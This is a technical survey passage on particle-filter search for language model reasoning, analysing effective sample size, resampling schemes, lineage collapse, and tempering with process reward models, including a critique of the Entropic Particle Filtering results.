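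Papers on language models often draw stronger conclusions from the ESS than it supports. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a filter to models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right, and it uses the model's own confidence as the score. With four paths, the final ESS was between 2.65 and 3.52 on four benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that the set did not collapse to a single dominant path. But an ESS of 2.65 is compatible with one path holding 56 percent of the weight and the other three sharing the rest equally. A high ESS also does not show that the paths differ meaningfully, since four near-copies with similar confidence would produce one too.

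The weighting formula can also limit the range of the ESS. Under the exponential rule, with scores between 0 and 1, the bound for weights between a and b gives an ESS of at least 79 percent of N. If a program resamples at every step with such weights, the ESS will never show degeneracy, even if twenty rounds of the same small preference eliminate a whole family of paths. Giannone and colleagues activate their remedy when the ESS falls to half of N or below. That could never happen with scores between 0 and 1 and weights that use only the latest score, so their program presumably accumulates scores over several steps or uses a wider scale. Their report that runs with a higher ESS tend to be more accurate is therefore hard to carry over to other weighting rules.

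The ESS reliably measures how strongly the current scores will shape the next resampling. To judge whether that strength is justified, a developer could estimate the true values of the paths on a sample of problems by running many continuations, then compute the ESS that those values would give. In the eight-path example, the true values give an ESS of 4.6. A PRM whose scores gave 7.5 would be understating the differences between paths or scoring them wrongly, and one whose scores gave 1.5 would be exaggerating the differences. A close match would not prove that the PRM ranks the right paths first, but a large gap in either direction would indicate a fault that measuring accuracy alone can miss.

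Many programs use the ESS only to decide when to resample, which they do once the weights have become uneven. The software behind *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples by default when the ESS falls below half of N. It copies and drops paths according to their weights, then resets every weight to the average. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) also carries weights forward until the ESS crosses a threshold, and warns that resampling reduces the variety of the paths.

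## Resampling: how often, and by which rule

Resampling moves computation to better partial paths, but because it draws at random, it can also delete a path that the scores did not rank low. Suppose the PRM in the eight-path example gives all eight paths the same score. Multinomial resampling still draws eight times, and each draw misses both route A paths with probability 6/8, so all eight draws miss them with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. Route A keeps its two places on average, but about one run in ten loses it entirely. If every path then runs to the end, resampling on these uninformative scores lowers the chance of at least one correct solution from 0.87 to 0.83.

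Accurate first scores raise that chance to 0.97 and misleading ones lower it to 0.75, so resampling immediately helps in this example only if the scorer ranks the two routes correctly more than about 55 percent of the time. A better drawing rule and a better schedule can both improve those odds.

### Four ways to draw the new set

Most resampling rules can be pictured as placing eight points on a ruler eight units long, with one unit for each place in the new set. Each path occupies a stretch as long as its expected number of copies, which is N times its normalized weight, and is copied once for every point that lands there. Under the misleading scores, each A path takes up 0.57 units and each B path 1.14.

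- Multinomial resampling puts each point anywhere on the ruler, independently of the others.
- Residual resampling first gives each path the whole-number part of its expected copies. Each B path gets one place and the A paths get none. A lottery for the last two places then uses the leftover fractions, so each draw picks route A with probability 4/7.
- Stratified resampling puts one point at random within each unit.
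- Systematic resampling picks one random position in the first unit and uses the same position in every other unit, so neighbouring points are exactly one unit apart.

Systematic resampling places its points one unit apart, so every stretch of at least one unit contains a point. If the two A paths are next to each other on the ruler, they cover 1.14 units together, so systematic resampling always copies at least one of them. Stratified resampling doesn't guarantee this, because their stretch can begin partway through one unit and end partway through the next, and the points in those two units can both fall outside it.

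The order of the paths matters in systematic resampling. If three B paths lie between the two A paths, the second A path starts exactly four units after the first, so the points hit both or neither. They miss both with probability 0.43, which is higher than under multinomial resampling.

| Rule | Chance of losing route A, all scores equal | Misleading scores, A paths adjacent | Misleading scores, random order |
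|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Residual | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stratified | 0 | 0 to 0.18, depending on position | 0.17 |
| Systematic | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove that residual and stratified resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling, and show that systematic resampling can. In their counterexample, two kinds of path alternate in order. If the heavier kind holds 75 percent of the weight, systematic resampling gives it either half or all of the new places. With 64 paths, its share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, against about 5 under multinomial resampling, and adding more paths does not reduce the 25. Shuffling the paths first removes most of the problem, and Douc and colleagues regard the case as probably rare. *Central limit theorem for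 the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) mentions a later counterexample, by Gerber and co-authors, in which systematic resampling fails to converge in a stronger mathematical sense.

Shuffling the paths would be a mistake in the eight-path example because it removes the guarantee for adjacent paths. A program that moves along the ruler writes out the copies of each path side by side, so families of paths stay adjacent after the first resampling without any sorting. The program would need to group paths only for the first resampling, by identifying first steps that take the same approach and putting them next to each other.

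### How the ancestries merge

The more often a program resamples, the more likely it is to lose a route entirely. If the eight paths keep equal weights and the program uses multinomial resampling, route A has disappeared in 10 percent of runs after one resampling, 23 percent after two and 46 percent after five. Eventually all eight paths descend from a single ancestor, so route A disappears in 75 percent of runs, which is route B's share of the paths at the start.

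Statisticians draw this history as a tree. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes its usual shape as a trunk, the distant history that all survivors share, topped by a crown of recent branches. In lineage collapse, the trunk has grown to include the early steps, so every surviving path begins the same way.

Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, prove that the height of the crown, the number of steps back to the last common ancestor of all N paths, is on average at most a constant times N log N, however long the filter has been running. The proof assumes multinomial resampling at every step and weights that stay between fixed limits. The constant is loose. With eight paths, the bound is about 150 steps even in its most favourable case, far longer than most solutions. In their simulations, which used 128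 particles to track plankton populations, the size of the tree followed the same pattern under multinomial, stratified and systematic resampling. They note one exception, which is that the collapse never happens under systematic resampling if all weights are equal at every step, because each path is then copied exactly once.

*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) shows that at a multinomial resampling event, two given paths come from the same parent with an average probability of 1/ESS. In the paper's large-N limit, it takes a number of resampling events nearly twice the ESS for a whole set to descend from one path. For eight paths, that is about 14 events with equal weights and about 8 if the ESS is 4.6 every time. These figures are rough because the theory is about large sets. But solutions in the experiments of Cinquin and colleagues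 averaged 9.7 steps, so a search that resampled eight paths after each step would often finish with all its paths sharing the same first step.

Repeated resampling can leave all surviving candidates with the same early steps, which harms a reasoning search more than a tracker. Jacob and colleagues recall that a filter's error about the current state can stay constant over time, while its error about the whole past path typically grows at least with the square of the elapsed time. An engineer tracking an aircraft mostly needs its current position, but a proof depends on every earlier step. If the first step is wrong, the surviving candidates all contain the same mistake, even if their later steps differ.

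Psychologists have used the same effect to explain why some sentences are hard to read. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) models a reader as a particle filter in which each particle is one grammatical reading of the sentence so far. In an earlier model of this kind (Levy et al., 2008), resampling could delete the less likely reading during the ambiguous stretch. If that reading was the right one, the model failed at the word that resolved the ambiguity. The model's chance of failure predicted how difficult people later rated the sentences.

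Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) isolate the effect of resampling by assuming that the extra words in a longer ambiguous stretch carry no information about which reading is right. Each reading's share of the particles then stays the same on average, but in a single run it drifts, and after enough words only one reading is left. They measure processing difficulty by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, and prove that the final word becomes harder to process, on average, with every resampling event. Their approximations indicate that the difficulty grows faster when the word supports the less likely reading, and that the growth per event is inversely proportional to the number of particles. Since no scorer makes a mistake in this model, the whole loss comes from resampling. The loss also depends on resampling after every word, because the weights stay equal during such a stretch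 and a filter that resampled only when they became uneven would not resample at all.

### When to resample

A program can resample after every step, after every block of a fixed number of tokens, or only when the ESS falls below some fraction of N, usually half. Many programs combine the last two and check the ESS at the end of each block.

Waiting to resample protects a path that the scorer underrates at first. Suppose the PRM scores route B at 0.8 and route A at 0.4 for several steps before it becomes accurate. If the program uses the ratio rule with multinomial resampling after every step, it loses route A before the first accurate score in 29 percent of runs with one misleading step, 45 percent with two and 65 percent with five. The misleading scores affect only the first resampling, because the ratio rule gives equal weights once the scores stop changing, so the later losses come from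 drift, the random variation in which paths get copied.

If the program resamples only when the ESS falls below 4, it never resamples in this period, because the ESS stays at 7.5. Both A paths are still there when the accurate score arrives, and the ratio rule then gives them 62.5 percent of the weight.

The ESS is always at least as large as the number of paths tied for the highest weight. With a threshold of N/2, the program therefore cannot resample while half or more of the paths share the top score. This protects an unusual minority from scoring errors shared by a uniform majority, even if the scorer is badly overconfident. For example, if six B paths score 0.95 and two A paths score 0.05, the ESS is still 6.2, above the threshold of 4. The protection weakens when scores within the majority differ widely, or when the program multiplies scores together so that small differences grow.

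The same threshold also prevents useful resampling when the first scores are accurate. These scores give an ESS of 4.6, just above 4, so the chance of success stays at 0.87 instead of rising to 0.97. A threshold of 5 would trigger resampling in this case, but still not for the misleading scores.

The most direct comparison of schedules comes from Power-SMC, Azizi and colleagues' filter without a reward model. It runs 64 paths, checks the ESS every 64 tokens and uses systematic resampling. They varied the ESS threshold on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

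| Resample when the ESS is below | Accuracy (%) | Resampling events per problem | Distinct parents after an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.6 | 0 | – |
| 16 | 74.6 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 32 | 76.2 | 7.0 | 13 |
| 48 | 75.6 | 12.0 | 18 |
| Every block | 75.2 | 19.5 | 22 |

Azizi and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to a short horizon. When the program resamples every 64 tokens regardless of the weights, it discards unconventional paths before their value becomes clear. The explanation is plausible, but one percentage point on MATH500 is five problems. They conclude from the 18-problem gap between never resampling and the best threshold that resampling too rarely does more harm than resampling too often.

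That advice may not apply to a search with a PRM. Power-SMC returns one path drawn in proportion to its final weight. Without resampling, one or two paths hold nearly all the weight, so the other sixty contribute almost nothing. Best-of-N does not resample either, but its scorer compares all the finished solutions, so it wastes much less by waiting until the end to select.

The counts of distinct parents also look too low. The last row has an average ESS of about 45, at which systematic resampling should keep at least one copy of well over 30 of the 64 paths. The reported count is 22, so the column may measure something slightly different.

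Duplicating a path means copying both its text and the language model's stored computations for that text. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, reorder these stored computations at each resampling instead of recomputing them. Their filter, Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo, also adjusts the number of paths according to the problem's difficulty. Like Power-SMC, it targets the model's own probabilities raised to a power. It solved 80.6 percent of MATH500, and 95 percent of problems took at most 73.7 seconds. At the same budget, a sampler that revises one solution at a time took up to 1,318 seconds for 95 percent of problems.

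Wang and colleagues report that the choice of resampling scheme made little difference to their results, but a low minimum ESS during a run strongly predicted failure. The second finding does not show that uneven weights cause failures, because a hard problem may well produce both uneven weights and a wrong answer, and raising the ESS would not make the problem easier.

Carmier and colleagues report another drawback of resampling at every step, in a filter that moves each path slightly at random after copying it. When the hidden quantity never changes, the error should keep shrinking as measurements arrive, but theirs leveled off. The random moves cause this, so the result applies only loosely to language models, for example to searches that rewrite parts of the copied text.

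### Keeping unequal weights

Multinomial, residual, stratified and systematic resampling all reset the weights to equality, so each path must receive a whole number of copies. A path whose expected number of copies is 0.3 is either dropped or raised to the same weight as every other path. Chopthin (Gandy and Lau, 2016) avoids most of this rounding by letting the new weights differ, as long as the largest is no more than a fixed multiple of the smallest. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language models with a maximum ratio of 5.83, which keeps the ESS after resampling at roughly N/2 or more.

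The program computes a threshold a from the current weights, chosen so that the expected number of copies adds up to N. It then treats each path according to its weight w:

- If w is below a, the path survives with probability w/a, and a survivor's weight rises to a.
- If w is between a and 2.91a (half the maximum ratio times a), the path passes through unchanged.
- If w is larger than that, the program splits the path into copies that share its weight.

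Under the misleading scores, the B paths have only twice the weight of the A paths, so Chopthin returns all eight paths unchanged. Route A then keeps both of its paths whether or not the program waits for a low ESS before resampling.

Chopthin differs from systematic resampling when one path dominates. Suppose one path has ten times the weight of each of the other seven, giving an ESS of 2.7. Systematic resampling makes 4.7 copies of the heavy path on average and keeps each light path with probability 0.47. Chopthin makes 2.6 copies on average and keeps each light path with probability 0.77. If the heavy path is the last A path and is weighted correctly, Chopthin lowers the chance of at least one correct solution from 0.97 to 0.90, because it leaves more places to route B. If the heavy weight is a scoring mistake and the only A path is one of the light ones, Chopthin raises its chance of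 survival from 0.47 to 0.77. No path is more likely to disappear under Chopthin than under systematic resampling, because a is at most 1/N.

The experiments compared Chopthin with systematic resampling in the Power-SMC setting, on three models and five benchmarks, with 32 paths. They used no learned scorer, and the weights are exact for the target distribution, so any difference between the two arms must come from resampling. A path with a low weight can still be correct, because the target favours solutions to which the model assigns high probability, and those are not always right. Chopthin raised coverage, the share of problems on which at least one final path is correct, in 13 of the 15 settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by at most 1.5 points in the other.

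The extra correct paths improved accuracy only if the final selection step picked them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing one path by weight gave 77.0 percent accuracy after systematic resampling and 78.0 percent after Chopthin. A majority vote that counts identical solutions once gave 79.4 and 81.4 percent, respectively. When both methods used the vote, Chopthin was more accurate in nine of the 15 settings, tied in two and less accurate in four, so its effect on accuracy is much less consistent than its effect on coverage.

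Another test on MATH500 kept Chopthin's allocation of copies but then reset all weights to be equal, which makes them wrong for the target distribution. This version ended with 15.2 distinct solutions out of 32, the same as the full method and more than the 13.0 under systematic resampling. Keeping the unequal weights, as the full method does, added 0.8 points of accuracy and 1.2 points of coverage. About half of the gain over systematic resampling thus came from which candidates survived, and the rest from keeping their unequal weights.

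### Preserving lineages in diffusion models

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues applied Chopthin to diffusion language models in *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026). Their lineage-preserving SMC builds on the self-rewarding filter described above, which weights paths by the model's own confidence. It replaces that filter's multinomial resampling with Chopthin and adds a floor on the weights. Before the ESS check, any weight below 1/N of the largest weight is raised to that level. The floor deliberately distorts the target distribution, but it stops one bad block from pushing a path's weight so low that any resampling rule would probably drop it.

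The experiment used 16 paths, filled in the text in blocks of 32 tokens, and resampled at the end of a block if the effective sample size (ESS) was below 8. A lineage is all the paths that descend from one of the original 16. The table shows the two components separately for LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, with the model's own confidence as the weight.

| Rule | Surviving lineages out of 16 | Paths lost per resampling event | Coverage (%) |
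|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 9.1 | 90.8 |
| Multinomial with floor | 6.3 | 8.5 | 92.5 |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.0 | 90.8 |
| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 7.0 | 93.6 |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 5.4 | 92.9 |
| Chopthin with floor | 10.0 | 3.6 | 94.2 |

Systematic resampling saved one more lineage than multinomial resampling and did not change coverage. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of scheme matters little when every scheme equalizes the weights. Multinomial resampling of 16 equally weighted paths would keep 10.3 of them on average, so chance alone would remove about a third of the lineages at the first event. The rest of the loss in the first row comes from uneven weights and repeated events. On the same problems, the second model, Dream-7B, came close to complete collapse, with 1.1 lineages left under multinomial resampling and 4.4 under the full method.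 Its coverage rose from 78.5 to 89.9 percent.

An analysis of the GSM8K runs estimated how likely multinomial resampling would have been to delete lineages that ended in a correct answer. For each solved problem, it took the highest deletion probability for any such lineage at any resampling event. Under the new method, this maximum was above one half on 87 percent of the problems that LLaDA-1.5 solved and 96 percent of those that Dream-7B solved. These percentages greatly overstate how often the answer itself would have been lost, because they reflect only the most endangered correct lineage at its worst moment, and other correct lineages often survived too.

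The experiments with a PRM are the most relevant to premature pruning. They used the weight p/(1 − p), where p is the average step score Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave the whole text so far. The program recomputed this weight at every block without dividing by the earlier score, so repeated resampling counted the early steps more than once.

| Model and problem set | Change in coverage (points) | Change in final accuracy (points) |
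|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH500 | +5.0 | +1.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Dream-7B, MATH500 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | +2.7 | +0.9 |

The changes here compare the new method with multinomial resampling. Coverage rose in all four cases, but the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy included zero each time. The same PRM guided the search and chose the final answer, so a path it underrated during the search may well have scored low at the end too. When the model's confidence was the weight and a separate reward model chose the answer, accuracy rose in all eight settings, by 0.8 to 18.3 points, and six of the gains were clearly above zero.

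### What carries over to process scores

Replacing multinomial with systematic or stratified resampling requires no extra calls to the language model or the PRM, and it removes the drift that occurs when the scores contain no information. Drift is a real risk when a PRM gives many paths nearly the same score, so the switch is worth making even though it barely changed coverage in the diffusion experiments. Grouping paths by approach before the first draw should help further, but none of these experiments tested it.

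A drawing rule can protect wrongly scored paths only up to a limit. If a rule returns equal weights and gives each path the right number of copies on average, the chance that a family of paths survives cannot exceed its expected number of copies. With scores of 0.05 for each of the two A paths and 0.95 for each of the six B paths, route A's expected number of copies is 0.14. Every such rule therefore loses route A at least 86 percent of the time if the program resamples at that point. To do better, the program must flatten the weights first, return unequal weights as Chopthin does, or delay resampling.

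Resampling only when the ESS is low is the safest of these when later scores are more reliable than early ones, and it works best with ratio weights. The threshold must suit the weighting formula. Under the exponential rule with scores between 0 and 1, weights based only on the latest score never bring the ESS down to the usual threshold of half the number of particles, so the filter would never resample and would amount to best-of-N with extra PRM calls.

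Chopthin and the weight floor make sense when the scorer sharply favours a few paths and is often wrong about them. A developer can check this by completing a sample of the light paths and counting how many succeed. If few do, the places Chopthin reserves for them would be better used for copies of the highest-weighted paths. If many do, the developer needs a way to select the final answer that does not repeat the PRM's mistake, such as a majority vote over distinct solutions. In the diffusion runs that used a PRM as the weight, however, this vote also did not consistently raise accuracy, despite the extra coverage.

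## Tempering: trusting early scores less

The most direct way to protect a path that the scorer underrates is to flatten the weights before the draw. Tempering does this by raising every weight to the same power, usually between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, an exponent of 0 makes them all equal, and values in between bring the ratio of any two unequal weights closer to 1. Many papers instead give the temperature, which is the reciprocal of the exponent, so a higher temperature means flatter weights.

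In the eight-path example, the misleading scores give each of the six B paths twice the weight of each of the two A paths. An exponent of one half reduces that ratio from 2 to √2, or 1.41. Route A's share of the weight then rises from 14 percent to 2/(2 + 6 × 1.41), or 19 percent, and the chance that all eight multinomial draws miss it falls from 0.29 to 0.18. The last two columns of the table give the chance of at least one correct solution if every path then runs to the end without further selection.

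| Exponent | Route A's share, misleading scores | Chance of losing route A | Success, misleading scores | Success, accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| ½ | 19% | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| ¼ | 22% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Tempering loses about as much when the scores are right as it gains when they are wrong. It also still selects paths at random, so an exponent of one half beats leaving the paths alone, which succeeds with probability 0.87, only if the scorer ranks the routes correctly at least 60 percent of the time. At that reliability, the full exponent does better still. One half is therefore never the best choice in this example with a single round of selection.

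The benefit of tempering depends on later scores. Suppose the second score is accurate and the program resamples again, with weights that account for the exponent it used the first time. The chance of success is 0.86 if the first resampling used the misleading scores at full strength, 0.89 if it used an exponent of one half, and 0.97 if the program skipped the first resampling. Tempering therefore avoids only part of the loss caused by the first resampling.

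If the later scores repeat the mistake, tempering only slows route A's decline. When a program multiplies scores together with an exponent of one half, route A falls to 14 percent after two steps and 7.7 percent after four, instead of after one and two steps with an exponent of one. No positive exponent can raise route A above its initial 25 percent while the scorer scores route B higher.

The effect of an exponent also depends on the formula for the weights. Most filters, except the one in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling*, weight a path by its score, the exponential of its score, or the odds, score/(1 − score). If A paths score 0.4 and B paths score 0.8, these formulas make a B path 2, 1.5 and 6 times as heavy as an A path, and the chances of losing route A are 0.29, 0.20 and 0.65. Odds weights with an exponent of one half still lose route A with probability 0.36, compared with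 0.29 when the untempered score is the weight.

The exception, *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), uses no PRM and favours paths on which the language model has recently been most certain. This signal has no fixed range, so one path could receive nearly all the weight. To prevent this, the method rescales the signals before turning them into weights, which amounts to tempering.

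### Annealing towards a known target

Tempering began as a way to sample from distributions with several separate peaks. A sampler that makes small random changes to one candidate tends to get stuck on the nearest peak. Simulated annealing (1983) starts from a flattened version of the distribution, where the candidate can move freely, and sharpens it in stages. In *Annealed Importance Sampling*, Neal (1998) points out that the result is inexact, because nothing ensures that the candidate ends on each peak with the right probability. This is a serious flaw for faithful sampling, though it hardly matters when the goal is only to find the highest peak.

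Neal's remedy is to give each run a weight. In the notation used for language models, the starting distribution is p(x), the final target is p(x) · r(x), and the distributions in between are p(x) · r(x)^λ, with λ rising from 0 to 1. Each run draws a candidate from p(x). Each time λ increases, the run multiplies the candidate's weight by r(x) raised to the size of the increase, then changes the candidate at random by a rule that leaves the current distribution unchanged. As the number of runs grows, weighted averages over the candidates approach the correct averages under the final target.

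Tempering helps only through the random changes, because if a candidate never moves, its factors multiply to r(x)¹, the same weight it would have received in one step. A language model search can move a finished solution only by rewriting part of it, and getting from route B to route A means rewriting it from the first step. Tempering also has no effect on a reward of 0 or 1, since both stay the same at any positive power.

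Del Moral and Doucet (2002) added resampling between the stages in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*. They call this step crucial because without it the weights collapse when there are many stages. They stop the exponent at 1 when the goal is to sample from a known target, and let it grow without limit when the goal is to find the single best candidate. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2006) published the general method in *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers*.

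Tempering can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when the moves are good. Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020), in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, work through an example with two bell curves of the same shape but different centres. If the centres are so far apart that it takes ten equal stages to keep the ESS at about half of N in each, a single weighting would need something like 10³⁰ samples. By their formula, which assumes that the moves at each stage produce perfect fresh samples, ten stages with 100 particles estimate the total Z with a relative error of about 32 percent.

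### Choosing the next exponent

A schedule fixed in advance may sharpen too fast on one problem and waste stages on another. The usual alternative is to set the schedule using the current particles, an idea that Dai and colleagues credit to *Inference for Lévy‐Driven Stochastic Volatility Models via Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (Jasra, Stephens and colleagues, 2011). The program picks the next exponent so that the ESS equals a set fraction of N.

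If four paths have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 and the target ESS is 2, the full exponent is too high because it gives an ESS of only 1.08. The ESS always falls as the exponent rises, so the program can find the right exponent by repeatedly halving the interval. An exponent of 0.5 gives 1.75, which is still too low, 0.25 gives 3.0, and 0.375 gives 2.3. The search ends at about 0.43, where the heaviest path holds 68 percent of the weight. After resampling and moving the particles, the program repeats the search for the remaining 0.57, or goes straight to 1 if the ESS there is already high enough. The search takes almost no compute because the program already has the rewards.

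*On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Beskos, Jasra and colleagues, 2013) proves that the estimates still converge to the right values when the algorithm uses the particles to set the exponents, provided the number of particles grows without limit. This gives little assurance for a search with eight or thirty-two paths. The schedule also inherits the weaknesses of the ESS. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) notes that, unless the program resamples at every stage, the ESS reflects all the unevenness since the last resampling and so misjudges the size of the next step. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for High-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2013) warns that outliers in the data can trigger unnecessary stages. An extreme PRM score could have the same effect.

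A tracking filter can also temper within a single step. *Monotone conservative strategies in data assimilation* (2025) describes a version that applies each measurement in instalments, with exponents that add up to 1 so that the target stays the same, and moves the particles slightly between instalments to keep them apart. Without these moves, instalments can make things worse. If a reasoning search applied the misleading scores in two halves and resampled after each, without changing the text in between, it would lose route A with probability 0.41, compared with 0.29 for one full resampling, because either round could eliminate it.

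### Flattening scores for safety

In language model search, developers usually use tempering to flatten early scores they distrust, with no plan to restore the full exponent later. This changes the target distribution unless the program corrects the weights.

After resampling in proportion to the square root of the score, the program corrects for the tempering by giving each survivor a weight equal to the square root of its score. Under the misleading scores, route A's share of the total weight is then 14 percent on average, matching the target, and the chance that at least one A path survives rises from 0.71 to 0.82. Ratio weights make the same correction automatically if the program divides by the tempered score it used last time, as the filter of Feng and colleagues does with its square roots.

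A program that multiplies tempered scores together and never corrects them samples from p(x) times the product of all the flattened scores. That target is not worth choosing for its own sake, but it may suit a developer who wants one right answer and doesn't trust the original target either.

Puri and colleagues propose another use of temperature, parallel tempering, which runs several filters at different temperatures so that the low-temperature one can take over promising regions that a high-temperature one has found. Their experiments cover only a special case, with several chains and a single iteration.

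### Entropic Particle Filtering

The most developed version of tempering for safety is Entropic Particle Filtering (ePF), which Giannone and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It changes Puri and colleagues' filter early in a run, when the scores are least reliable. It can optionally score one further step of each path before resampling.

At each step the program computes weights from the PRM scores and then the ESS. If the ESS is below half of N, it recomputes the weights at the temperature

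(N / ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The pseudocode takes the logarithm of each score before exponentiating, so the untempered weights are proportional to the scores. The ESS can therefore fall below half of N, though only when the highest score is more than 5.8 times the lowest.

The four weights above, 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, come from the paper's illustration of a collapsed set. Their ESS is 1.08, so N/ESS is 4/1.08, or 3.7. A tenth of the way through the run, the temperature is 3.7 × 0.9, or 3.3, and the exponent is 1/3.3, or 0.30. Raising the weights to this power and renormalizing them cuts the heaviest path's share from 96 to 55 percent, so it gets about two of the four places instead of nearly all. The ESS rises to 2.7.

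The printed formula contradicts its description, in which the exponent gradually approaches 1 towards the end of the run. At t = T, the formula gives a temperature of zero, which is an infinite exponent. This would put all the weight on the top-scoring path, as in the version of annealing that looks for a single best candidate. The implementation avoids this because the pseudocode never lets the temperature drop below 1, and the experiments use the method only in the first half of the steps. In that half, 1 − t/T is at least one half, and N/ESS is above 2 whenever the method acts, so the temperature is always above 1 and the lower limit is never needed.

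The exponent reaches 1 in a sudden jump, however. With 32 paths and an ESS of 1, the temperature is still 16 at the halfway point and 1 immediately afterwards. T also has to be set in advance, because nobody knows how long a solution will be. The experiments cap runs at 300 steps. If T is that cap, a solution that ends before step 150 is subject to tempering throughout.

The threshold creates a second jump. Suppose seven of eight paths score 0.16. If the eighth scores 0.93, the ESS is just above 4 and the eighth path keeps its 45 percent of the weight. If it scores 0.94, the ESS is just below 4, the temperature at the start of the run is 2, and its share falls to 26 percent, so it gets fewer copies despite its higher score.

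Giannone and colleagues tried two other schedules. One sets the exponent to H + (1 − H) × t/T, where H is the entropy of the weights divided by its maximum, so H is 1 for equal weights and near 0 when one path dominates. This schedule does rise smoothly to 1. The table shows the four weights after applying each schedule at three points in a run, with a fixed exponent for comparison.

| Schedule | Top path's share at 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% |
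|---|---|---|---|
| No tempering | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Fixed exponent of ½ | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| ESS formula as printed | 55% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| ESS formula, temperature at least 1 | 55% | 77% | 96% |
| Entropy formula | 48% | 80% | 94% |

The other alternative is a linear schedule. The paper describes it as a decay but prints it as k × t/T, a temperature that starts at zero and rises. With k = 2, the value in the paper's plot of the schedules, and a lower limit of 1, this formula would have no effect in the first half of a run. It is presumably a misprint. On AIME 2024 and 2025 with two models, Giannone and colleagues found the ESS schedule the most consistent of the three. They did not test a fixed exponent, which would have shown whether reacting to the weights is worth the added complexity.

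### Overconfident scores, ESS and accuracy

The argument for ePF rests on two empirical claims. The first is that PRMs overrate unfinished solutions. Giannone and colleagues cut solutions to 128 MATH500 problems at 1,000 tokens, scored the fragments with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and estimated each fragment's true chance of success by sampling continuations. The differences between the scores and these estimates skewed clearly towards overconfidence, and a weaker PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B did worse.

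They conclude that overconfidence makes the weights uneven, but the histogram does not establish this. If a PRM overrates every path by the same amount, proportional weights become more even. Their plots of weight variance on AIME are better evidence for the problem ePF addresses, because they show a few paths dominating early in ordinary runs.

The second link is between ESS and accuracy, and the paper reports that success on AIME 2025 correlates strongly with the ESS. The plot on Giannone and colleagues' conference slides has three marked accuracies, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.29, and three listed methods: the ordinary filter, ePF, and ePF with the extra scoring step. It seems to contain one point per method, for one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Since ePF raises the ESS by construction, the plot shows that two methods that raise the ESS were also more accurate. It cannot show that the higher ESS caused the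 improvement, or that runs with a higher ESS are more likely to succeed than other runs of the same method.

### Results

The main experiments ran four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters with 2 to 32 paths. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B both guided the search and chose the final answer. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME, averaged over the five path counts and five runs.

| Contest and model | Best-of-N | Particle filter | ePF |
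|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-0.6B | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-0.6B | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 |

ePF beat the ordinary filter in six of the eight settings, by 2.2 points on average over all eight. With 30 problems in a contest, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the largest gain, from 19.8 to 25.1, is between one and two problems.

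The tests on four other problem sets used random subsets of 128 problems. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 60.2 to 66.4 percent, or eight problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose by one or two problems on three of the sets. On GSM8K it fell from 96.2 to 95.8 percent.

The paper claims up to a 50 percent relative improvement in "task reward", which appears to be the score of the final output, since the paper discusses it among measures other than accuracy. A method that searches longer under a PRM's guidance can find answers that the PRM scores higher but that are no more likely to be correct.

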